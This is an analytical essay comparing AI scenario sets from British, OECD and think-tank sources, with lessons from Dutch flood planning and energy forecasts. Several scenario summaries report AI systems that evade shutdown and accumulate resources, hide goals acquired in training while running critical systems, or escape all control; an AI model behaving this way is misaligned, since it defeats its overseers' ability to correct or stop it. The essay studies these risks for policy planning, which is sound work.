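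Works on that scale outlast the forecasts behind them. When the Netherlands published new national climate scenarios in 2006, planners had to update strategies based on the old ones, and the government wanted a method that depended less on any particular set of scenarios. Researchers responded by asking how much change each measure could withstand before it stopped meeting its objective, rather than starting with how the sea might change by 2100. They call this limit an adaptation tipping point.

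Suppose a dike is high enough until the sea rises another 50 centimetres. That would take 100 years at 5 millimetres a year, or 50 years at 10 millimetres a year. A new climate scenario changes how long the dike will last but not the 50-centimetre limit, so the planners do not have to start again.

This works only if the objective is precise. In a teaching example about an imaginary river, the Waas, the aim is to have no more than about 7 days a year when boats cannot sail. The average over the past 25 years was 29 days a year, so the existing policy is past its tipping point even without further climate change.

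Planners then connect the measures into adaptation pathways, sequences in which a new measure takes over when the previous one reaches its limit. They draw the pathways like a metro map, where each line is a measure that ends at a tipping point and stations show where the country could change to another line. The map also shows which first steps would close off later ones. For instance, a town that builds houses beside a river may no longer be able to widen the river there. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* combined such maps with monitoring and produced an adaptive plan for the Rhine delta. The Dutch government's current Delta Programme has adopted the approach and helped to develop it.

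An adaptive plan needs signposts, which planners use to decide when to switch to a different course of action. The events they are trying to prevent, such as extreme floods, are too rare to reveal a trend. Suppose the chance of a certain flood rises from 1% to 2% a year. The chance of going 20 years without such a flood falls only from 82% to 67%. Planners could therefore learn very little from such a period. A quantity they can measure every year, such as average river flow, may give an earlier and more reliable signal.

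The signal must also come early enough for the country to act on it. Suppose that replacing the dike takes 20 years. If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, the planners can wait until it has risen by 40 centimetres, because the last 10 centimetres will take another 20 years. But if the rise then accelerates to 20 millimetres a year, the last 10 centimetres will take only five years, and the new dike will be 15 years late. To be safe against that acceleration, they would have to start building after a rise of only 10 centimetres. At the original pace, this means starting in 20 years instead of 80, which removes much of the benefit of waiting.

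The same problem affects the grid example. Suppose Plan E starts like Plan A but includes monitoring and preparations for a switch, at an extra €5 billion. It costs €45 billion under slow change and €65 billion under steady change. If change is abrupt and the switch comes in time, it costs €85 billion, and its greatest regret is €15 billion, lower than Plan C's. If the switch comes too late, it costs €155 billion, more than any other plan. For E's average cost under abrupt change to match C's, the switch would have to succeed six times out of seven. Planners who choose E therefore rely less on predicting which future will arrive, but they need a well-founded estimate of how quickly it could arrive and how quickly they could respond, and in an AI crisis they might have weeks instead of decades.

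Decision makers can also use waiting for a signal as an excuse. Lempert and colleagues warn that they sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice or leave it to their successors. A genuine adaptive plan names the indicator, the value that triggers action and the action itself, and sets aside money for that action. Even then, a later government may ignore the trigger.

Planners can shorten the response time by doing the slowest parts in advance. They can reserve land beside a dike, obtain the permits, and lay foundations wide enough to carry a higher wall. If the sea continues to rise slowly, some of the money spent on these preparations will bring no benefit for decades. Plan C involves the same kind of loss when change is slow.

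## How scenario sets for advanced AI are built

A government department that wants to test a policy against different AI futures can use a published scenario set instead of writing its own. The most detailed official set is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which Britain's Government Office for Science published in June as a shared baseline for all departments. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises its members on policy. Their paper concentrates on how capable AI could become.

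Two think tanks pay more attention to power and security. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Europe, covers how fast AI develops and how many organisations control it. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a 2026 report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota for Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), deals with threats to states. It came out of a workshop with about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives.

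Almost everything in these sets is context, whereas RTE's six electricity mixes were choices open to France.

### From uncertainties to a handful of stories

The British set has six critical uncertainties. Capability is how far AI improves by 2030. Distribution and model access covers how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and who can afford to use the models. Security covers whether AI does what its operators intend and how much harm malicious people can do with it. Adoption is how widely people use AI and how much they let it do unsupervised. Labour displacement is how far AI replaces workers instead of helping them, and global cooperation is how far governments agree on common rules.

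The team scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. The two ends are plausible extremes for 2030, so a 1 for adoption still means people use AI widely, and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the Government Office for Science uses five of them. For an earlier edition, it used morphological analysis to cut 32 combinations to 13, from which experts chose five. The new edition keeps many of the old themes but has new narratives, and adds the Augmented Growth scenario to balance the risks with more opportunities.

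| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The capability scores correspond to three trajectories. A score of 1 means progress has slowed and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. A 3 means progress has continued and AI matches most people at most of these tasks. A 5 means progress has accelerated and AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The scores are rough judgements and are not entirely consistent within the document, which gives Slow Burn a 3 for distribution in the main text but a 2 in an annex.

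CFG used yes-or-no statements instead of scores. It started with 25 factors and kept nine, looking for ones that do not simply cause one another. Each has a definition that someone could check later. For example, "automated AI R&D" means that AI can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times faster. Nine statements give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Ruling out one pair of values, such as an arms race between America and China without automated AI research, removes 128 of them. The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories and revised them with 20 experts.

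The resulting scenarios, Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, have two endings each. CFG arranges them on two axes to help readers navigate: fast or gradual progress, and centralised or decentralised development. Some of the endings came from criticism. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but experts suggested that the rivals might settle into a long, wary standoff, so Arms Race now has an ending for each outcome.

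Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers into 30 scenarios. They picked five to draw attention to neglected security risks, and deliberately favoured extreme scenarios. Three of the five feature superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive tasks.

Choosing scenarios for their relevance is sensible, but it makes a set gloomier than its writers expect the future to be. CFG, for instance, left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It left them out because it considered them less useful for policy, not because it thought them unlikely. Readers therefore cannot judge how likely an alarming future is from the share of alarming scenarios in a set.

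Agreement between the sets is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the teams overlap. Hobbs, Docherty, Cass-Beggs and da Mota all advised CFG, and the British team thanks Hobbs, among other experts, for advice or review. The fastest British and OECD scenarios even describe robots in almost the same words.

### Equal technology, different outcomes

Two of the British trajectories each contain two scenarios, so readers can see how much depends on factors other than AI capability. In Slow Burn, shares in AI companies fall sharply in 2028, much of the public opposes the technology, and companies worry about legal liability. Businesses adopt AI about as slowly as they adopted electricity in the early twentieth century. AI adds little to economic growth, but defences against its misuse mostly keep up.

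AI is no more capable in Open Frontier, but the best open-weight models are almost as good as the best proprietary ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can run and modify it. Businesses can adapt these models cheaply, and adoption is about as fast as that of the internet. Criminals can also strip out the safeguards. Attackers generally outpace defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then accumulate resources and evade attempts to shut them down. Planners who assumed that slower progress would mean less danger would be unprepared for this scenario.

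The middle two scenarios differ mainly in what happens to workers. In Augmented Growth, companies use AI to produce more with roughly the same staff, partly because law and custom keep people involved in most tasks and partly because computing power is scarce. Wages rise, people spend more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, companies automate many jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers they replace find new work. Unemployed people spend less, which cancels almost all the growth that AI should have brought. Much of the profit also leaves Britain, because two American companies dominate the market.

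Take-Off has even more job losses, but its economy grows rapidly because wealthy owners of capital spend heavily and invest in more AI. The difference between this boom and the weak growth of Transformation Economy therefore depends partly on who receives the profits and where they spend them. This mechanism is reasonable, but the Government Office for Science does not estimate how much spending it would take.

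The set has no scenario in which AI is very capable but few people use it. Adoption scores at least 4 in every scenario with a capability score above 1. The Government Office for Science accepts that low use of very capable AI is possible, if access is restricted or if laws, institutions and public attitudes limit adoption. A department that provides public services might want to add this case, since it could have excellent technology available and be unable to use it.

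### The evidence for each pace

Hobbs and colleagues describe four classes of scenario to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and support them with published research and expert interviews.

A stall would mean that existing methods hit a fundamental limit soon after 2025 and nobody found a replacement. For years, AI models have improved predictably as developers trained them with more data and computing power, but these "scaling laws" are patterns in past results and may not hold for larger models. Some experts believe today's systems rely mostly on sophisticated memorisation, and that their enormous knowledge hides weak reasoning. Other researchers have found signs of real abstraction inside the models.

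Progress could also slow because developers have already made the easiest improvements. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and earns a reward for correct answers. This method works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Its gains seem to carry over to other kinds of work less well than gains from earlier training methods did. An AI system might therefore become excellent at proofs but remain mediocre at managing a project.

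One argument for continued progress is that its main inputs can keep growing. The computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that this growth could continue until about 2030, when electricity supply would start to limit it. Better algorithms also halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold improvement each year.

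If computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, multiplying the two rates gives a combined gain of about elevenfold a year. If a shortage of chips stopped the growth in computing power, the combined gain would fall to 2.8-fold, and perhaps further, because researchers may need ever more computing power to discover better algorithms.

Acceleration depends mainly on AI speeding up its own development, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, AI assistants helped programmers complete tasks 26% faster. Another trial found the assistants slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although the developers thought they were working faster. These results date from 2025 or earlier, so they may not apply to newer tools.

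Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four classes. This does not make the classes equally plausible. The evidence for continued progress includes measured growth rates, while much of the evidence for a stall consists of reasons why growth might stop.

Their paper also scores AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation. Level 5 is human performance, and the best systems of late 2024 were at level 2 or 3 on every ability. Two variants of each scenario allow for uneven progress. In variants such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital Only AI", progress broadly continues but particular abilities lag. These variants are useful for a ministry concerned with one kind of work, such as nursing, where physical manipulation may matter more than reasoning. The scale stops at human level, so it can't show how far a superintelligence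 would exceed people.

### How Take-Off breaks the trend

In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI already does a large part of AI research, but each improvement is harder to achieve than the last because computing power and good data are scarce. In Take-Off, an AI system that is better at research helps build a better successor, which builds the next one sooner. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and make decades' worth of scientific breakthroughs in years.

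Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to develop one generation of AI. If each generation halves the time needed for the next, five generations take about 23 months. If each shortens the next by only 5%, because the laboratory still has to wait for chips, five generations take about 54 months. In both cases AI helps build its successor, but only the first would look like a take-off.

Which case is more realistic depends on how much of the research AI can speed up. If AI does a share a of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

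1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips takes up half of research time, even an infinitely fast AI researcher can only double the pace. To reach CFG's threefold threshold, AI would have to take over work that now accounts for at least two-thirds of research time. The British team gives no figure for this share, although the boundary between its second and third trajectories depends heavily on it.

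In Take-Off, the pace of AI progress changes because the system works differently, with human researchers no longer determining how fast AI improves. The team represents this by telling a different story about research, much as a modeller would have to rewrite an equation.

CFG also tried to quantify the break using RE-Bench, a test of seven AI research problems on which a score of 1 represents a strong reference solution. The best AI system scored 0.75 in 2024. The top score rises by 0.05–0.1 a year in CFG's gradual scenarios and by 0.2–0.25 in most of its fast ones. In Takeoff, it accelerates after passing 1.5 and exceeds 1.7, above which CFG thinks only a superintelligence could find new solutions. CFG derived these figures from the stories, so the figures help readers compare the scenarios but are not evidence that a take-off will happen.

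CFG's original list of 25 factors included an even sharper break, a "discontinuous take-off" in which a developer goes from automating half of AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. CFG left it out of the nine core factors because it would mostly affect the chance that AI has harmful goals, which the core factors already covered. But a transition that fast would also leave governments very little time to respond, whatever the AI's goals.

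The British Take-Off combines fast progress with a loss of control. The leading AI system acquired its own goals during training, hides them skilfully, and now runs critical systems. Officials dismiss the warning signs because America and China are racing each other. The story is coherent, but combining the two makes it hard to tell which dangers come from speed and which from AI that resists human control.

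Cass-Beggs and da Mota distinguish scenarios by whether anyone can control superintelligence and by how many companies or countries do. In "Hypercompetition", at least two have superintelligence they can control, and in "Hyperpower" only one does. In "Rogue ASI", nobody can control it. They doubt that people could control a superintelligence at all, but include the first two scenarios because some companies and policymakers are counting on control. The comparison is useful because reliable control would not prevent a war between two AI powers or tyranny by one.

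### The slow cases and AI in 2026

Progress in Slow Burn is slow only compared with recent years. AI keeps improving until 2028, and then progress slows. By 2030 it writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, and completes tasks in these fields that would take an experienced person days. It remains worse than skilled people at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work, and still needs occasional help.

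In software, leading AI systems are already close to this. The Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that in February 2026 these systems could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours about half the time. In May, METR reported at least 16 hours, or two working days, for a newer model. Developers have released stronger models since, but METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this measure cannot show how much the models have improved.

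The remaining gap is mostly in reliability and range. In May, the longest task AI could complete with an 80% success rate was only 3.1 hours. METR also tests AI on well-defined tasks, which are easier than projects with vague goals and several people to satisfy. Slow Burn therefore requires a moderate advance in programming by 2030 and a larger one in work such as dealing with people on a user's behalf.

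Hobbs and colleagues based their slow scenarios on information up to October 2025. In "Progress Stalls", AI stays at roughly that level until 2030, but it is already more capable than that. In "Progress Slows", AI handles well-scoped tasks that take people hours or days, which the best systems already do in software development.

CFG's Plateau is easier to check because its timetable is more detailed. It correctly predicted that coding agents would be routine for software teams by mid-2026. But it also predicted that progress would flatten and investors would lose interest by late 2026, and neither has happened. According to the Government Office for Science, outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% in 2025. A plateau could still begin later, but from a higher level of capability and with many more data centres already built.

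The Plateau scenario can also end abruptly. In 2027, after two years in which progress gradually flattens, a fictional company called FrontierAI gambles on a training run five times larger than any before. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares collapse, and people get used to cheap, modest tools. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival releases an open-weight model of similar ability. Within months, a research group removes the model's safeguards and automated hacking spreads around the world.

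The slowest case is Cass-Beggs and da Mota's "AI Stall", in which the AI of 2030 is only slightly more advanced than that of 2026. They call this highly unrealistic and use it to show what wider adoption of existing AI could do on its own. The economy and the risks of cyberattack and terrorism still change considerably, so even a department that expects AI progress to stop now would be wrong to plan for a world like today's. Adoption could still grow a lot in Britain, where, according to the Government Office for Science, only about one firm in four uses AI and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms do.

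### Probabilities and costs

| | Government Office for Science | Hobbs and colleagues | CFG | Cass-Beggs and da Mota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | 2030 | Year by year from 2025, in some cases to 2032 | 2030 |
| Axes | Six uncertainties, scored 1–5 | Pace of AI progress | Speed and concentration of development | Capability, human control, number of leading developers |
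| Scenarios | 5 | 4, with 8 variants | 5, with 10 endings | 5 |
| Fastest case | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 | AI matches or surpasses people in most or all abilities; one variant is superintelligence | AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Probabilities | None | None | None | None |
| Costs | None; economic effects in words | None; capability scores | None; two technical measures | None; unpriced recommendations |

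None of these teams gives its scenarios numerical probabilities, although the Forecasting Research Institute did so for its three. Hobbs and colleagues consider the future too uncertain for that. CFG thought about likelihoods but decided they would distract readers from the decisions leading to each outcome.

Scenario reports still include some judgements about likelihood. The Government Office for Science places likelihoods outside its scope, but in its key findings it expects a few companies to continue to dominate frontier AI, which counts against Open Frontier, the scenario in which many companies and countries compete. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall unlikely, and argue that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would justify preparing for it. Readers have to collect these remarks themselves, and might not notice that they amount to weighting the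 scenarios by likelihood.

The sets also have no costed trade-offs like those in RTE's study. The Government Office for Science describes growth, productivity and consumer demand in words such as "modest" and "substantial". One of its few figures is for the Augmented Growth scenario, in which the economy could grow by up to a third during the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. This figure gives the possible size of a benefit but not what the government would have to spend to obtain it.

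The OECD paper's tables record capability scores and test results. CFG estimates progress in automating research and the computing power used in the largest training runs, but neither is a cost to a government. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend retraining, income support and stronger cyber defences without pricing them. A finance ministry can use Transformation Economy to ask whether a retraining scheme would still work when half of the displaced workers cannot find jobs, but must calculate the cost itself.

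### Scenarios without British policy

The Government Office for Science leaves new action by the British government out of its scenarios so that departments can test their own policies against them. If the Transformation Economy scenario already included a national retraining scheme, an official who added another would find it hard to tell what the new one achieved. Because the scenario has no such scheme, the official can compare the same future with and without one. Departments can also share one set of scenarios without first agreeing on what the government should do.

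One of CFG's nine factors, by contrast, is a binding agreement on AI safety among at least 20 countries and regions, including America, China and the EU. This lets readers explore how such an agreement might come about and what could undermine it. But to judge whether the agreement is worth having, they would need a version of the same future without it.

Leaving policy out of a scenario can make the results of policy look like outside conditions. In Transformation Economy, Britain relies on foreign data centres because its energy is expensive and its planning rules are restrictive, both of which the government can influence. A team that treats the whole story as context might prepare for dependence on foreign suppliers and overlook the possibility of reducing it.

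The omission also makes the worst scenarios poor forecasts. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, many people lose their jobs and there are mass protests. A real government would probably respond long before 2030, with taxes, benefits or restrictions on AI, though it might respond badly. These scenarios work as stress tests because they show what policy would have to deal with. But using them as a baseline would exaggerate the benefits of acting, as happened with the climate pathway RCP8.5.

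The more hopeful scenarios also include British policy decisions. In Augmented Growth, the countries that agree on safety standards include the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, one of which is Britain. The scenario also has much better public services, most of which the government runs or pays for. A department that compares Augmented Growth with Slow Burn could therefore credit better technology with results that also required good government. Before testing a policy, the department would benefit from marking every event in the story that depends on a British decision.

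## Whether a handful of scenarios can contain an abrupt change

The published AI sets have only four or five scenarios each. If AI changes abruptly, at least one of those scenarios needs to resemble what happens, or departments will have tested their policies against the wrong futures. Nobody can check scenarios for 2030 yet, but energy planners have published scenarios for about half a century, and the target dates of many have passed.

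### What energy scenarios missed

In a 2017 paper in *Nature Energy*, Felix Creutzig and five colleagues compared past projections of solar power with what the world had built. They reported that solar capacity grew by an average of 38% a year between 1998 and 2015, and that model projections had been consistently lower. Because growth compounds, capacity increases about 240-fold in 17 years at 38% a year, but only 22-fold at 20%.

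More recently, in June 2024, *The Economist* compared forecasts of solar capacity with what was built. In 2009 the International Energy Agency expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar power by 2030, a figure it passed in 2016. The campaign group Greenpeace came closest with 921 gigawatts, which sounded wildly optimistic at the time, but capacity passed 1,400 gigawatts in 2023.

Solar power should have been easy to project. It was already growing fast in 2009, so a planner only had to assume that this growth would continue for a while. The models projected slower growth because of the costs and limits that analysts had entered.

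A larger collection of scenarios is more likely to include an abrupt change, but it gives less guidance. In 2021 Marc Jaxa-Rozen and Evelina Trutnevyte compiled 1,550 global scenarios for solar power and found that their figures for 2050 differed by a factor of about a hundred. Scenarios from the IPCC's collection consistently had less solar power and higher costs than those from elsewhere. A government that read only the IPCC's scenarios would have seen a narrower range than the experts as a whole were considering. It would have seen the wider range by reading all 1,550, but would have learned mainly that the future of solar power was very uncertain.

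Trutnevyte and three colleagues had also reviewed old British energy scenarios in 2016. They found that the scenarios tended to reflect the policy concerns of their time, and that some later developments fell outside the range. Britain's switch to gas shows how this can happen. Gas generated almost none of the country's electricity in 1990 and nearly 40% in 2000, after the government had privatised the industry, Europe had lifted its restrictions on burning gas in power stations, and engineers had developed more efficient turbines. A planner in 1980 could have varied oil prices, economic growth and the number of new reactors in dozens of ways without producing a scenario that included this switch.

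### Where the 2023 British set could lose a break

British officials hurriedly wrote their first AI scenarios in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. The published version, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), explains the steps the team took to narrow the possibilities to five scenarios. Each step could have excluded an abrupt change.

The team started with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five. Capability, for example, combined six of them, including autonomy, self-improvement and understanding of the physical world. At the high end of the capability axis, AI acts without human input, improves itself and operates in the physical world. Grouping the uncertainties made the exercise manageable, but the axis could not separately represent AI that automates its own research but cannot do simple physical tasks such as stacking a shelf.

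The team then gave each of the five groups two extremes that were plausible for 2030. They considered superintelligence possible but unlikely by then, so they made it a "wildcard", a shock that officials could use to test their plans. It still appeared in the document, but no scenario described how it would come about or what Britain would be like afterwards.

Five groups with two ends each give 32 combinations. The team tested every end against every other and eliminated combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Ends from different groups form 40 pairs, and rejecting one pair removes the eight combinations that contain it. If the team worked only by rejecting pairs, it must have rejected at least three to remove 19 combinations, so each judgement had a large effect on which combinations remained.

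Some of those judgements relied on how the industry looked in 2023. Experts thought that highly capable AI fit best with controlled access, because large companies would probably have developed it. They did not rule out other combinations, and the final set includes Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which open-source developers make the breakthrough.

Finally, experts voted on the 13, which helped the team choose five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". GO-Science does not name the eight rejected scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell whether one of them contained an abrupt change that the others lacked. Voting on individual scenarios is also an awkward way to get variety, because two similar scenarios can both be popular, while one that nobody ranks highly may be the only one to cover a particular danger.

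The team scored the five chosen scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Global cooperation never scores above 3. The team left out largely benign futures because it wanted scenarios that would challenge policymakers, and this choice ruled out a sudden diplomatic success.

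### How the 2023 set has aged

The clearest failure is at the low end of the capability axis. In 2023 the team set that end for 2030 at AI limited to "call and response", which answers one request at a time under human oversight. By 2026, according to the Government Office for Science, AI systems could plan and carry out long tasks with little human help, so the low end was obsolete four years before 2030.

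The Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario did include autonomous agents, which open-source developers build by combining several narrow AI systems. These agents can plan long tasks and learn to use new software. They take most people by surprise in the late 2020s, and the large companies need a few weeks to catch up. In reality, capable agents arrived several years earlier, and the large companies led their development. Shell's planners made a similar mistake in 1973, when they expected an oil crisis but got its date and trigger wrong.

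The 2023 scenarios also list "turning points" for 2025, which readers can now check. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, a conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips, and open-source researchers respond by developing systems that need less computing power. The second part resembles what happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs. But the world did not run short of chips as the scenario described, and the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025.

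AI Disrupts the Workforce has aged worse. Its turning points include a worldwide shortage of data centres that pushes developers towards narrow systems for particular industries. In reality, developers built larger data centres and more general systems. The scenario also relies on high-quality training text running out. In 2023, GO-Science cited an estimate that this could happen as early as 2026, but the later edition says it may happen before 2030 and might not stop progress.

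Public interest in AI was another misleading signal. The 2023 team noted that visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen for three months in a row. By late 2025, about 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

The Wild West scenario came closer to what happened. In it, authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models, and British users adopt them because they do certain tasks well. China has since become the leading supplier of open-weight models. None of the five 2023 scenarios matches 2026 as a whole, but together they describe much of it. A department would have learned more by reading the set as a list of possible events than by trying to work out which scenario was coming true.

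### What the 2026 edition gained and lost

The Government Office for Science kept the method but rewrote the evidence and all five narratives. For planners concerned with abrupt change, the most important change is the Take-Off scenario, in which AI improves itself and outperforms experts at virtually everything. Less than three years earlier, the team had treated something similar as an unlikely wildcard. The new edition also includes successful diplomacy, with allies agreeing on shared safety standards in Augmented Growth.

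To make room for Augmented Growth, the team merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off because the two overlapped. Both include the danger of powerful AI that nobody fully controls, but in Unpredictable Advanced AI anyone could download the most capable AI, while in Take-Off the United States controls access to it. The 2026 set therefore has no scenario in which AI is both extremely capable and widely available.

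This is a significant loss, because a government would need very different policies for thousands of unknown users than for a few large companies. It is also an odd time to drop the scenario, because the same document estimates that open-weight models are only about three months behind comparable closed ones.

The 2023 set had two versions of very advanced AI. One was open, unsafe and not widely used, and the other was closed, fairly safe and in use almost everywhere. The 2026 set has a more abrupt change but shows it in only one form, because the highest level of capability appears only in Take-Off, together with poor security, heavy adoption and almost no global cooperation.

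Comparing scores between the editions can also mislead. The team lowered the capability score from 3 in Wild West to 1 in its successor, Open Frontier, partly because the new scenario describes a slowdown. But a score of 1 in 2026 means far more capable AI than a 1 did in 2023, so readers have to compare the descriptions instead of the numbers.

### AI 2027 and its first marks

A scenario set is hard to grade because its writers can usually point to one scenario that looks partly right. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it tells one story, almost month by month, and splits into two endings only in late 2027.

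In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By March 2027 its AI programs better than any human, and by September its AI outperforms the best human AI researchers. Superintelligence follows within months. In one ending, the company and the US government slow down and keep control. In the other, they race against China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented 2027 as a plausible date, though some of them thought a later date was more likely.

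They also included numbers that readers could check. For example, they predicted that by mid-2025 coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software faults. The best models scored about 75% that August.

In February 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025. On the numerical measures, progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Most of the other predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, a score that should have risen from 50 to 70 in a year would have reached only 63. If that pace continued, the superhuman programmer would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, which moves the date from March 2027 to March 2028.

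This is a respectable result for such a detailed story, and much closer to what happened than the official solar projections were. Scenario writers also rarely publish their own errors. But a team that grades itself chooses which predictions count, how to combine them, and whether a vague statement came true. Someone who expected AI to stall might have given more weight to the test score predictions that were wrong. Since the original text is public, independent graders could repeat the grading.

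A more basic limit is that the grades cover only 2025. In *AI 2027*, progress continues fairly smoothly until AI takes over AI research, which is when the abrupt change begins. Good grades for 2025 show that the team understood the trend, which makes the rest of the story somewhat more credible, but they do not test whether progress will suddenly accelerate.

### How much five scenarios can cover

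Some of the gaps in these sets are unavoidable. Five uncertainties with two possible outcomes each produce 32 combinations. A scenario describes one combination exactly and differs from five others in only one uncertainty. Five scenarios can therefore come within one uncertainty of at most 30 combinations, however well the team chooses them.

In general, five scenarios with n uncertainties can come that close to at most

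5(n + 1) / 2ⁿ

of the combinations. With the six uncertainties in the 2026 British set, the share falls from 94% to 55%. With ten it is about 5%. The team had good reason to separate job losses from adoption, but doing so left much more space between the scenarios.

Covering pairs is much easier, and it may be enough, because a break often becomes dangerous when two conditions coincide, such as very capable AI and open access. Six scenarios can include all four combinations of high and low for any two of as many as ten uncertainties. In one scenario, all ten uncertainties are at their low end. Each uncertainty is at its high end in three of the other five scenarios and at its low end in the remaining two. There are ten ways to choose three scenarios from five, so each uncertainty can have a different three. Any two of these trios share at least one scenario, in which both uncertainties are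 high. Because the trios differ, each uncertainty is also high in a scenario where the other is low.

Software testers use this kind of design to find faults caused by two settings interacting. A scenario team would have to adjust it, because some pairs are incoherent and each combination has to make a readable story. But with a simple table of pairs, the British team would have seen that its 2026 set no longer included a scenario in which AI is both very capable and widely available.

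In 2016, Henrik Carlsen and colleagues proposed a more formal way to choose a varied set. Their method combines variety with scenario discovery to find a small set of scenarios that all threaten the plan but differ as much as possible from one another. This avoids variety that is irrelevant to the decision. A computer could also have compared all 1,287 possible sets of five scenarios from GO-Science's shortlist of 13.

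### Letting a program choose

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that generates the sequences of events as well as selecting them. The analyst lists the possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes. The analyst also specifies what the actors want, how many events a story may contain, and which facts distinguish one outcome from another. The program discards stories in which actors have no motive, events lead to nothing further, or the ending is one the organisation already expects. It then returns one story for each remaining outcome, without ranking them by likelihood.

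In the main example, the program starts from the relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of war and peace. With no more than five events per story, the program found eight outcomes. Five of the pairs went to war in at least one of them. By January 2026, three of those five had actually fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other ten pairs, which stayed at peace in every story, had not fought.

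Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three wars, but random picking is a weak baseline. Iran was already hostile to Israel, Ukraine and the United States in the starting data, and naming just those three pairs would have caught two of the wars. The program caught the third by naming two more pairs, which is a modest improvement.

Abdelwahed and colleagues also designed the program after the wars had started, although they used only earlier data for the starting position. They reasonably call the comparison an illustration rather than a test in its own right.

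The set was weaker on how the wars would combine. All three were under way in June 2025, but no story contained all three, even when the limit rose to seven events. This matters to planners because three simultaneous wars could strain trade and weapons supplies in ways that no single war would.

A second example, on shipping, shows the effect of the limit even more clearly. The program found that ships might have to avoid the Suez route, as they did from December 2023. It missed the next step, in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo and other manufacturers stopped production in Europe because parts were late. The model included everything needed to produce a factory stoppage, but a stoppage could only follow a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which already exceeded the limit of five events.

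### Keeping a set current

A set can also miss a change because it is out of date. The 2023 British scenarios are dated January 2024, but the government did not publish them until April 2025. That was three months after DeepSeek's release and almost four months into the year with the "turning points". The replacement followed 14 months later.

One remedy is to publish more often, as Britain's energy system operator does. Another is to leave out details that age quickly. The 2026 British team says it avoided tracking individual models and concentrated on what people would still do better than AI in 2030. This will probably make the scenarios last longer, but it gives readers fewer early signs that one of them is going wrong.

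Abdelwahed and colleagues use a script to update the starting position from recent news reports and economic data, and the program then generates a new set. An analyst could do this every week at little cost. But the script does not update the list of possible actions. During a drought in 2024, the shipping company Maersk sent some cargo across Panama by train to avoid the canal. The analysts had not included rail in their model, so the program could not have suggested it, even with current data.

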